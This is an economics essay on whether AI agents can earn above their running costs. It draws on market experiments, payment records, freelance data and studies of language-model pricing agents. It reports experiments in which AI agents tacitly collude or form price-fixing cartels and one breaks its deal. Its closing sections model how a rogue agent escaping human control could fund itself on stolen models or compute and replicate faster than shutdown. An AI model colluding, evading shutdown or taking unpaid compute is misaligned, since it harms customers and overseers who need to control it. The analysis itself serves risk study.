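In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market where contractors do pay for the compute they use. Its 25 agents run on five small models and trade real tasks such as data analysis and document editing. Each agent receives tasks from a simulated owner and has to hire another agent to do them, and it can also bid for tasks that other agents post.

The owner's reward for a completed contract is:

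reward = B × m × c/s

B is the number of similar tasks in the contract, c is the usual compute cost of one attempt, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and m is a markup. Liu and colleagues set B at 10 and m at 5. If an attempt usually costs 10 cents and half of all attempts succeed, the reward is $10. A contractor that uses the usual amount of compute spends $1 on the 10 tasks, plus whatever it spends on bidding and other decisions.

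This contract therefore creates nearly $9 of surplus, which the winning bid splits between the two agents. If contractors competed as the theory predicts, bids would fall to a little over $1 and the hiring agent would keep almost all the surplus. Liu and colleagues report how bids differed between models, but not whether they moved towards cost as the market went on.

*Diagon* gives evidence about the costs that a price has to cover. A contract for a single task could not cover the cost of the compute that agents used for bidding, choosing a contractor, checking the work and settling the bill, so each contract is for ten tasks. For very small jobs, bargaining may cost more than the work, and a seller who charged only for the inference used to do the job would then lose money.

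Contractors also had to allow for underpayment, because the hiring agent inspects the finished work and can pay as little as half of the winning bid. About 14% of adequate work earned less than 95% of the agreed price. Even if hiring agents had paid only half in all those cases, a contractor could have made up the loss by bidding about 7.5% more, so underpayment alone would not keep prices far above the cost of compute.

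Every six rounds, a copy of the richest agent replaces the poorest. When the researchers replaced three agents every three rounds instead, the agents ended up with less money, as expected from stronger competition, but the quality of their work also fell. The number of agents stayed at 25, so this experiment tests faster turnover rather than free entry.

A bidder also needs to know its own costs. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, gave six models 93 real software repairs and had each model forecast its chance of success and the number of tokens it would use. All six underestimated the tokens, some of them enormously. Three of the models show the range:

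| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 |

The researchers turned these forecasts into bids by adding a penalty for failure to the break-even formula for agents that earn money only when they succeed:

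break-even bid = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p))/p

With a $2 penalty for each failed repair, an agent that succeeds 81% of the time needs about 48 cents per successful repair to cover its penalties, before token costs. Gemini's average forecast of its own success rate implies that it needs 15 cents, while GPT-5.2's implies $1.16. Each bid had to be below a random price limit between zero and $1. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although they were equally good at the repairs.

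Gemini's overconfidence did it little harm. It made about 30 cents a task because it had no rivals and a winner received the price limit rather than its own bid. If several overconfident agents had bid against each other, they could have pushed the price below 48 cents and all lost money. Competition can therefore keep prices below cost until sellers correct their estimates or give up.

Sellers should be able to correct much of this error. When the researchers told each model about its record on other tasks, the average forecast success rate rose from 73% to 81%, close to the actual rate of 79%. The models still underestimated their token use, but a company that sells thousands of repairs can work out its average cost from its own bills.

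### Buyers that accept the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested how well AI buyers compare offers. In its simulated market, some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks their agents what they offer, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses.

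The best models got nearly the best possible results for customers when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality.

A seller gains little by cutting its price if the buyer has already accepted another offer. Sellers would then have more reason to pay for faster computers, so their surplus might go to compute suppliers instead of customers. But the bias toward early offers may not last, since the experiment used models from 2025 and a customer could tell a shopping agent to collect five offers before choosing.

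### What agents have earned so far

Several websites where agents look for paid work opened in early 2026, including ClawGig, ClawTasks and Dotblack. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, they share the basic features of freelance platforms for people, such as listings, bids and public profiles, but adding another agent is cheap and clients struggle to tell which agents are good.

There are larger records for x402, a system that lets software pay for data, online services and computing power in digital dollars. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced every x402 payment they could identify on the blockchain network Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They found 137 million payments worth $44 million, but 21% of the payments were fictitious, such as those an account made to itself, and another 64% were between accounts in the same linked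 group. They could trace only about $188,000 from apparently independent buyers to services in the main public catalogue, though sellers outside it may also have made genuine sales.

The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, with payments directed to 811 addresses. Of these addresses, 624 had received a payment, and their median revenue over the whole period was $3.96. Ninety-seven had taken in $100 or more. Two operators had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates and together earned about $2,234 from them, or roughly 11 cents per listing.

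These figures show how crowded a market can become when a new listing costs almost nothing. Ling and colleagues measured revenue rather than profit, though, and a service with no customers earns nothing whatever its price, so the figures do not show that competition drove prices down to cost. Most of the listings may have been of no use to anyone. Unlike in the work discussed so far, the sellers in this market offer access to data and tools rather than bidding for jobs.

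Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted x402 payments on the same network over 30 days, up to early August 2026. They found 11.6 million payments averaging 5.5 cents, and about five sellers for every buyer. The average seller took in $7.58. If operators were still paying themselves as often as Ling and colleagues found, sellers earned much less than that from real customers.

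Few records compare an agent's earnings with its running costs. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post published under an AI agent's name, does so for one agent. The agent had a budget of $30 a day. It earned $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client, then nothing for the rest of the 79 days. It also tried writing for two technology sites, but both shut down its accounts.

On those figures, the agent spent $47 for every dollar it earned. It failed because it could not find customers, not because it had to match a rival's low price. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a 2026 funding request for a similar test, rightly cautions that one agent run by one person cannot show whether agents in general are unable to pay their way or whether that agent is just not good enough.

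An agent that found customers at human prices could make a large profit. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per computer task. An open-source agent cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. These costs include failed attempts, and the quality of the agents' work fell short. If customers had accepted only half of the Claude agent's work, it would have cost $4.78 per accepted task, still less than a fifth of the human price.

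How much of that gap a seller could keep depends on competition. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test based on real freelance projects, includes two measures that illustrate the extremes. "Dollars earned" is the full human price of every project an agent completes. "Autoflation" is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when the cheapest method, human or AI, is used for each one. If an agent completes a $1,000 project for $5, its dollars earned are $1,000, as if it had no competitors. Autoflation is based on the $995 saving, as if the customer paid only what the work cost.

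### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms have a longer record of what happens to sellers when a cheap substitute arrives. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, compares the work people do using ChatGPT with the jobs clients post on Upwork, a freelance platform. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, the number of posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

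Categories of work that were more common on ChatGPT than on Upwork tended to lose share of Upwork posts, while the others tended to gain share. This pattern held in 43 of 63 categories. Within software, web development's share of all posts fell by 2 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while mobile development's rose by 2.3.

In the study, posts that involved AI had fixed budgets about 52% higher than other posts in the same category and month, but their hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days if the job involved AI. Clients were therefore buying larger projects at nearly the same hourly price. These figures compare one kind of post with another, so they don't measure changes in freelancers' total income.

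Earlier studies found clearer losses. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) summarises research on a leading platform, where posts for writing and coding work that AI could easily do fell 21% relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared. Freelancers in the most affected occupations lost jobs and earnings. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites evidence that experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse. A good reputation helps a freelancer compete for posted jobs, but doesn't help when clients stop posting them.

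*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings fell without significant changes in their prices, so they lost income mainly because they had less work. Steady prices don't necessarily contradict the theory, which predicts falling prices, because translators have other ways to make a living and will not work for a few cents an hour to match a machine. Some leave, and the jobs that remain may be the difficult ones that AI does badly, which would keep the average rate up. The price of an ordinary translation can also collapse outside the platform without appearing in its records.

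Freelance data therefore support the first half of the argument, that cheap AI takes work from more expensive sellers, but they provide almost no evidence about what sellers of an agent's work earn. A client who translates a document with ChatGPT pays OpenAI for a subscription, or pays nothing, and nobody in between sells the translation. This suggests that sellers can also lose their surplus when a task is simple enough for customers to run the agent themselves, because a seller can then charge only for the trouble it saves them.

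### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining comes closer to free entry by machines than any of these markets. Miners run computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. The first to find a solution adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and receives new bitcoins, plus fees from the people making those transactions. About every two weeks, Bitcoin's software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that miners find a block roughly every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Since April 2024, each block has paid 3.125 new bitcoins, or about 450 a day across all miners.

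An additional machine therefore produces no additional bitcoins. It only takes a share of the reward from the others, as in the bounty contest.

Suppose the reward is worth $40 million a day and every machine is the same. Each one uses $5 of electricity a day, and its owner needs another $3 a day to recover the purchase price. With 4 million machines, each earns $10 a day, $2 more than it costs, so people buy more machines. At 5 million, each earns $8, which just covers its costs, so nobody gains by adding another.

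Suppose the value of the reward halves to $20 million. This can happen because the price of bitcoin falls or because a rule halves the number of new bitcoins about every four years. Each of the 5 million machines then earns $4 a day, which is less than its electricity costs. Owners switch machines off until 4 million are left, earning $5 each. Those owners cover their electricity but recover none of what they paid for the hardware. They keep running the machines because that money is already spent, but nobody buys new ones until revenue rises or hardware gets cheaper.

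Miners with cheaper electricity still make money at that point. A more efficient machine also gives a miner an advantage, but the manufacturer can sell the same machine to other miners. As they install it, the reward per guess falls and the advantage disappears.

Mining most closely resembles the work of AI agents when that work is routine and anyone can check it. A miner needs no customers, reputation or sales staff, because the network pays whoever finds a valid solution. The agent that earned $50 in 79 days had no such guaranteed buyer. Demand also differs from mining, because cheaper agents can attract work that nobody would have paid for at the old price, so more sellers can enter the market before their surplus disappears.

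When prices fall, most bitcoin miners accept any revenue that covers their electricity, because their specialised machines can do nothing else. The owner of a server that runs AI agents can rent it to somebody else, so the price of an agent's work cannot stay below the market price of compute for long.

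## What can hold earnings above cost

An agent can earn more than its running cost for much longer than it can earn less, if something stops rivals from offering the same work at a lower price. Sometimes the obstacle is only a head start, and the surplus ends when rivals catch up.

### Lower costs than rivals

Suppose one seller in the invoice market finds a way to use 30% less compute. Its compute cost falls from 60 cents a batch to 42, and its average cost falls from $1.10 to 92 cents. Rivals' average cost is still $1.10, so the price stays there and the seller keeps 18 cents a batch. At 10,000 batches a month, one set-up earns $1,800 a month above cost. If rivals take three months to match the saving, that comes to $5,400. The price then falls to 92 cents, and the saving goes to customers.

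If the improvement cost $4,000 to develop, the seller gains $1,400. If it cost $10,000, a seller with one set-up loses money and a seller with two just about breaks even. Cutting the compute bill by another 30% every three months would keep the seller ahead of competitors, but each cut would save less because the bill would already be smaller. Over a year, the quarterly gains would be $5,400, $3,780, $2,646 and $1,852.

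A seller can earn a temporary surplus by being first. A lasting surplus requires something rivals can't reproduce, such as a site beside a dam, and its owner can usually charge the agent for using it.

The seller collects the temporary surplus if the saving comes from its own software. If the saving comes from a better model, every seller can switch to that model and the developer can charge for it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on a coding test run by the software company Cursor, Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 a task, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. A seller who had spent months making Fable a third cheaper would have lost that lead the day Opus 5 went on sale. Developers' leads are also at risk. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, an AI newsletter, reports that Meta set off a price war with its model Muse Spark 1.1.

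A seller can also earn more than its rivals by finding the right price sooner. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated a market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every sale. An agent built on a language model earned 71–72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds against four older kinds of pricing software. Most of those programs learn by trial and error from their own sales, and need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near cost. If prices changed once a minute, 2,000 rounds would take 33 hours, while the slow programs would need between ten weeks and 19 years to settle. The agent's lead largely disappeared against programs that also learned from their rival's prices.

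### Reputation and identity

A copy of an agent works as well as the original from the start, but it has no reviews. Suppose a working repair costs $2 to deliver, and buyers pay $2.50 to a seller with a good record. A newcomer with the same agent might have to charge $1 for its first 300 repairs to build that record, losing $300. It then makes 50 cents a repair and needs 600 more repairs to recover the $300.

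If sellers can expect many more than 600 repairs after building a record, more of them will build one, and the extra 50 cents will shrink until it only just repays the early losses. Reputation can therefore keep prices above running cost permanently, but in the long run much of the difference is a return on the investment in building a record. Sellers who built their records before anyone else tried gain the most.

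An agent's track record belongs to an account, so whoever controls the account collects the earnings above cost that the record brings. An owner can run a thousand copies of an agent under one account, and every copy has the account's reputation, while the same agent under an unknown name starts without one. If buyers come to trust a model rather than a seller, every seller who uses the model benefits from its reputation, and the developer can raise its fee.

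Reputation keeps rivals out only if it is hard to fake. Public registries of agents' identities and ratings have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical threshold for trust. An established agent's reputation gives it little protection against a newcomer that can buy one friendly review. A platform can make faking harder by tying each record to a verified person or company, which also makes it harder for a new copy of an agent to trade without an owner.

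Another weakness of reputation is that a seller can profit by cheating and abandoning it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that cheats once, keeps the money and returns under a new name. If a good record earns an agent $500 a month and takes three months to rebuild, losing it costs $1,500 plus the price of a new identity. A client who trusts that agent with $5,000 is therefore taking a risk. For large jobs, buyers may want a deposit or an owner they can sue, and a good record alone won't win the work.

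### Private data and learned skills

An agent that processes one company's invoices might learn that a certain supplier always puts the tax in the wrong column, and save this in its notes. Such notes can make a large difference to how well an agent performs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had an agent built on GPT-4 set prices for a seller with no rivals. The agent settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs when it could read its notes from the previous round, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them.

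The notes were two short text files. Anyone who obtained them could start a copy of the agent with the same experience, so this surplus lasts only while somebody, usually the agent's owner, keeps the files private. If the client insists on keeping the notes, it can give them to a cheaper agent, and the seller loses its advantage.

Data about the market can also help keep an agent's earnings above cost. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) let one agent see its rival's past prices while the rival saw only its own. In a typical run, the better-informed agent settled at $1.55, just under the other's $1.60, and took more of the sales. A rival could remove this advantage by buying the same data, and a firm that sold the data could charge both for it.

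### Lock-in, networks and busy periods

Suppose a customer would have to spend $600 of staff time to connect a new agent to its accounts and check the results. If the customer sends 1,000 batches a month and plans a year ahead, switching would cost it 5 cents a batch, so its current seller can charge up to 5 cents a batch more than a rival. This surplus goes to the agent's owner, who could replace the agent with a cheaper one without telling anybody. But sellers who expect such a surplus will offer free set-up or an early discount to win the customer, giving much of the surplus back in advance. Agents could also shrink the surplus by doing the switching work themselves.

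A service has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Network effects may be the hardest of these advantages to copy, because a rival that duplicates a marketplace's software does not gain its buyers and sellers. The surplus goes mainly to the marketplace's operator, which can raise its commission until the sellers of agents' work keep little.

When orders surge at the end of the tax year, the price of a batch can rise before anyone adds capacity. If servers are short, most of the gain goes to whoever owns or leases them. The agent's seller keeps it only if something else delays new capacity, such as a week of tests that customers require before a new set-up may handle their accounts. If a batch sold for $2 that week, a set-up that had already passed the tests would handle about 2,300 batches and make about $2,100 more than usual.

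### Licences and minimum prices

A law that allows only licensed accountancy firms to process invoices would not necessarily keep the price up. If ten firms have licences and each can run as many copies of the agent as it likes, they can undercut one another down to $1.10, as Bertrand's two sellers did. The price stays high if the law also requires an accountant to check every batch, because accountants' time is then scarce. The surplus goes to the accountants, and running more copies of the agent would only increase the demand for their time.

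A minimum price protects earnings only if entry is limited too. Suppose the law sets the minimum at $3 a batch. A set-up costs $1,000 a month plus $1 a batch, so it makes a profit if it handles more than 500 batches a month. New sellers keep arriving until each set-up handles only 500, although it could handle 10,000. The average cost is then $3 a batch, which leaves the sellers no surplus. Customers pay nearly three times the competitive price, and the extra money pays for set-ups that sit idle 95% of the time.

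### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Sellers can also set a minimum price among themselves. Openly agreeing on one is illegal in most countries, but sellers may reach the same result without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can collude this way.

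Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices and could remember both prices from the previous round. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The products differed slightly, so even competing sellers would charge about $1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

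profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how the programs learned. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price when both were charging $1.78. The other program dropped its price to about $1.54 in the next round, and both then returned to their earlier price over several rounds. The cut usually left the first program 3–4% worse off. Prices stayed close to the competitive level when programs had no memory or cared only about immediate profit, so the retaliation seems to have kept prices high.

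The gain was still above 77% when the products were identical, and 76% when one seller's costs were half the other's. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a real business probably would not wait that long.

### Language models raise prices faster

Fish and colleagues avoided that obstacle by using language models, which need no training for the task. In the same market, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was software.

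The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the instructions repeated the profit goal. When the researchers instead told agents that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, prices were lower but still averaged $1.69, well above $1.47. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make undercutting more tempting, had almost no effect.

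Fewer than 1% of the sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but most of those sentences warned against them. To test whether the warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Its prices averaged $1.79, and its profit gain was about 43% by the measure Calvano and colleagues used. The more capable model still priced well above the competitive level.

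Instructions also mattered in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, where competition should push each bid up to the item's full value. Each agent kept 11.5% of that value on average when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when they stressed that higher bids win more often. The trade-off is reversed when agents bid for work, such as repairing a discount code, because higher bids mean higher profits and lower bids win more often.

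Routine work is closer to the market in Bichler and colleagues' experiment, because a buyer has no reason to pay more for one of two identical repairs. When the two competing agents were of a kind that saw all recent prices and set a new one every round, sellers kept 85% of the difference between cost and the most that buyers would pay. When both were of another kind, which saw only a summary of its own results and chose a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, sellers kept 5%.

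The information available to the sellers accounted for most of the difference. In a related test with slightly different products, either hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the sellers' prices and the competitive price. On the AI-Work gig platform, publishing past winning bids lowered prices because sellers used them to undercut one another. Two similar sellers can instead use such information to check that neither has cut its price.

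These are all simulations, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning programs pose. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

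### What breaks collusion

The temptation to cheat grows with the number of sellers. Suppose n sellers share a market equally, and one can take the whole market for a single round by undercutting, after which the price falls to cost and nobody makes anything. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Each seller does better to keep its price up if:

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With two sellers, a dollar earned in the next round has to be worth at least 50 cents today. That minimum rises to 80 cents with five sellers and 99 cents with a hundred.

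The experiments broadly agree. Calvano and colleagues measured the gain in profit, while Keppo and colleagues measured how far a small open-weight model from DeepSeek raised prices above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Profit gain, Q-learning programs | Price above competitive level, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | Not tested | 3% |

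Prices rose more with three language models as sellers than with two, but with five, collusion never became stable within 1,000 rounds. The number of sellers is not decisive, though. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, four agents that could see each other's prices charged the highest price allowed from round 74 to the end.

Agents that reprice every minute may be able to collude in larger groups than people can. A dollar a minute from now is worth almost as much as a dollar now, so even a hundred sellers could meet the formula's condition for collusion if they noticed every price cut immediately. Sealed bids would hide those cuts. Fisher (2025) also describes theoretical work suggesting that better forecasts might tempt sellers to cheat when demand is about to be high.

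Current models collude openly when they can communicate, but they don't always keep their agreements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 business simulations. In a later test by the same company, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), drinks cost the models $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then dropped its own price to $2.14. If each model would have sold 100 bottles at $2.15, Sol would have made a profit of $65 by keeping the deal, compared with $192 by taking all 300 sales at $2.14.

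An agreement can also fail because the sellers make decisions differently. In Keppo and colleagues' study, two agents raised prices by 22% when both took future profits into account, but by only 10% when one considered only the current round. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program reduced the increase to between 2% and 8%, and their prices never stabilized.

None of these experiments allows free entry, which would be a harder test of collusion. The closest is a version by Calvano and colleagues in which one extra seller entered and left at random. The profit gain fell below 60%, but the market never had more than three sellers. If invoice sellers colluded on $3, newcomers could undercut them and end the agreement. Or the newcomers could charge $3 too, and the work would spread across more sellers until each set-up handled 500 batches. Collusion would then keep the price high,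 but no one would earn a surplus, as happened with the legal minimum.

A newcomer might choose not to undercut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) studies a market where the first seller uses one common type of learning program. It proves that if the newcomer earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices will end up above the competitive level and both sellers will profit. The result covers only a single newcomer, and hundreds could enter if agents can be copied.

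Sellers might also divide up the work instead of agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products split the market between them. Two agents could do the same, with one handling invoices and the other translations, but a third seller could still enter either trade.

### Would copies of one model collude more easily?

Two copies of an agent with the same instructions and information are likely to reason in similar ways, so each is more likely to guess correctly what the other will do. In an extreme case from *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), identical programs that learn without any randomness always end up colluding in a simple game where each player can cooperate or defect. But many kinds of program that keep making some random choices never collude in the long run, and language models usually have some randomness in their output.

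Experiments with language models in similar games support the same conclusion. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that most models cooperate no more with other models than with copies of themselves. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation collapsed whenever a small model that tended to defect took part.

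In Lee's pricing experiment, running sellers on copies of the same model did not guarantee successful collusion. Lee put four sellers in each market, using inexpensive models from four developers. The sellers in a market all ran on one model, split evenly between two, or each used a different one. Lee ran each of these 11 line-ups 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. Four copies of Claude achieved 79% of the possible profit gain, four of Gemini 72%, and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT achieved none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

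Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Markets with two models were on average about as collusive as markets with one, and only the market with all four was significantly less collusive. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the price increase almost unchanged, at 21%, though the pair took more than twice as long to reach it.

In Lee's mixed markets, the model that did the most to raise prices earned less than the models that followed it. Gemini set the highest opening price, while DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and made more of the sales. If all four sellers charged the monopoly price, each would make 20 cents per potential customer. If one of them then cut its price to $1.50, it would make 34 cents and the others would make 8 cents each.

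Sellers have a reason to make their copies behave differently. When Fish and colleagues paired two GPT-4 agents with different instructions, the one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A seller who notices this can rewrite its own agent's instructions, and its rivals will probably do the same. Copies are therefore most likely to keep colluding when one company controls them all, as in Hanson's copy families.

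If independent sellers colluded, the surplus would go to the agents' owners at first. The developer of a closed model could then take part of it by raising its fee. A developer or seller could also discourage collusion. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, two agents built on GPT-5-mini charged 57% more than the competitive price when told to maximise long-run profit, but 29% less when also told to avoid collusion. Keppo and colleagues point out that sellers have little reason to add that instruction.

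## What a rogue agent could keep

A rogue agent that keeps its own earnings still sells to the same customers as every other agent. If those customers can get a task done elsewhere for $1.05, they won't pay the rogue agent $1.10. For each task, it keeps the market price minus its running cost.

The highest-cost lawful seller that customers still need sets the price. Suppose most lawful agents can do a task at a cost of $1.00 but can't take on all the work, so the remaining customers use lawful sellers whose cost is $1.05. The price then settles at $1.05 for everyone. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding if its expected revenue over a day or a week at least covers its operating cost. To fund itself in this market, a rogue agent has to do the task at a cost of $1.05 or less.

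### Four rogue agents in one market

| Rogue agent | What it pays per task | What it keeps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost as most lawful agents | $1.00 | 5 cents |
| 20% higher cost, from having no legal standing | $1.20 | Loses 15 cents |
| 30% lower cost, from greater efficiency | $0.70 | 35 cents |
| Normal costs, but somebody else pays for the compute | $0.40 | 65 cents |

The agent with ordinary costs makes as much as a lawful agent would, but no owner collects the money. At 10,000 tasks a month, it keeps $500. The agent with the 20% penalty loses money on every task and can't stay in this market.

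A rogue agent can have both a penalty and an advantage. If c is the lawful cost, q the penalty and e the efficiency gain, then:

surplus = price − c × (1 + q) × (1 − e)

With a 20% penalty and a 30% efficiency gain, the task costs the rogue agent 84 cents and it keeps 21 cents. It has to be 12.5% more efficient than its lawful rivals to break even with that penalty.

Escaping human control does not make an agent more efficient, so its advantage must come from something else. The agent might be a copy of a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell, which would make it better than any model its competitors can use. Or it might run on a stolen copy of a model that everyone else pays a fee to use. If that fee is 20 cents of a lawful agent's $1.00 cost, the rogue agent's cost is 80 cents and it keeps 25 cents. It gains nothing from the stolen copy if an open-weight model does the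 job equally well, because its competitors then pay no fee either.

The last row of the table assumes that compute makes up 60 cents of the lawful cost, as in the invoice example. Only 5 of the 65 cents is a surplus from the agent's work. The other 60 cents is the value of the compute, like the gain from the old lease. Here that 60 cents comes from whoever pays for the machine, who may be a victim of theft or a sympathiser who donated it.

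Unpaid compute can still support a rogue agent until the victim notices or the donor loses interest. As with the cheap power beside the dam, rivals can't easily get more of it, so competition doesn't remove the agent's gain while customers still need sellers who pay for their machines. One forum commenter speculated that an agent good at hacking could take over more than 90% of the internet, but offered no evidence, and most computers on the internet could not run a large model.

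### Why its costs might be higher

A rogue agent has trouble making ordinary business arrangements. Fagan notes that under existing rules an ownerless AI cannot establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee it, although it might in theory create a partnership or a memberless limited liability company. Qu and colleagues add that an agent has no personal identity to show a bank, so it would depend on suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. Even a well-funded agent stops running if its hosting company shuts down its only server.

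To survive, a rogue agent has to start new copies at least as fast as people shut them down. The replacement cost per task depends on how long each copy lasts. If replacing a copy costs $30, including prepaid server time and unfinished work, and a copy completes an average of 200 tasks before it is shut down, replacement adds 15 cents a task. If converting currency and paying go-betweens add another 5 cents, the total cost is $1.20 a task, the figure in the table.

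If each copy lasted for 2,000 tasks, replacement would add only 1.5 cents per task. The rogue agent's cost would be $1.065 per task, and it would still lose 1.5 cents on each one. When lawful sellers have a margin of only 5 cents, a small cost disadvantage is enough to keep the rogue agent out of the market.

Customers might also demand a discount from a rogue agent, since they would have nobody to sue if the work went wrong. A 10% discount would lower its price to 94.5 cents a task, and an agent with ordinary costs would lose 5.5 cents on each one. The agent could hide that it is rogue, but doing so might also cost money.

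New technology could reduce these handicaps. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents identities that don't depend on a human operator, digital wallets, contracts that run on a blockchain, and verifiable records of past work. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes secure hardware in which an agent can generate and seal its own keys, so that even the person who launched it can't extract them or sign in its place. These tools let a lawful agent trade without an owner, but they could also make a rogue agent cheaper to run and harder to stop.

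Avoiding tax would offset some of the penalty. Marginal Revolution's *At what rate should we tax AI workers?* (2023) points out that untaxed AI labour would have a marked advantage over taxed human labour. A rogue agent's tax advantage over lawful agents would be smaller. If 8 cents of a lawful agent's $1.00 cost were sales tax, a rogue agent that avoided the tax but bore the 20-cent penalty would have costs of $1.12 and lose 7 cents a task.

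### When rogue agents multiply

The 5-cent surplus also depends on rogue agents being rare. Suppose customers want 10,000 tasks a day, and lawful sellers with a cost of $1.00 can do 9,000 of them. If rogue agents with the same cost can do a little more than 1,000, customers don't need the sellers whose cost is $1.05. The price falls to $1.00, and the rogue agents keep no surplus.

If an agent with a cost of 70 cents controlled all its copies, it could serve the whole market at just under $1.00 and keep almost $3,000 a day. But if the copies acted independently, the price would fall to 70 cents.

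A rogue agent would therefore have the same problem as one of Hanson's clans, with even fewer ways to enforce the rules, because no court would uphold an agreement between rogue copies. The copies might cooperate anyway because they shared a goal, but a copy whose only goal was to keep itself running would have a reason to take work from the others.

### Whether it helps to have no owner

Having no owner to pay doesn't let an agent undercut its rivals, because the price of compute already includes the equipment owner's ordinary return. If a server rents for $2 an hour, perhaps 30 cents of that is the return to whoever bought the machine, and an ownerless agent pays the same $2 as an owned one.

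Buying the server would not lower the agent's cost either, since it could rent the machine out for the same $2. An agent that wanted only to keep running might work for as little as $1.70 an hour, which would cover its power and the eventual replacement of the machine but leave nothing to save for a second one. An agent with the same costs that charged $2 could put 30 cents an hour towards another server, so over time the agents that demanded a return would own more of the hardware.

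If an owner spends time they value at $100 a month looking after a set-up that does 10,000 tasks a month, that adds a cent to the cost of each task. An agent with no owner avoids this cost, unless it spends as much on compute to look after itself.

The larger difference is who gets the surplus. At a price of $1.05, an owned agent's 5 cents goes to a person who may spend it on a holiday, while an ownerless agent can use it to buy more compute. This difference also disappears when competition reduces the surplus to zero. An ownerless agent can still keep running then, because its revenue pays for its next hour of compute.

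### Surviving with nothing left over

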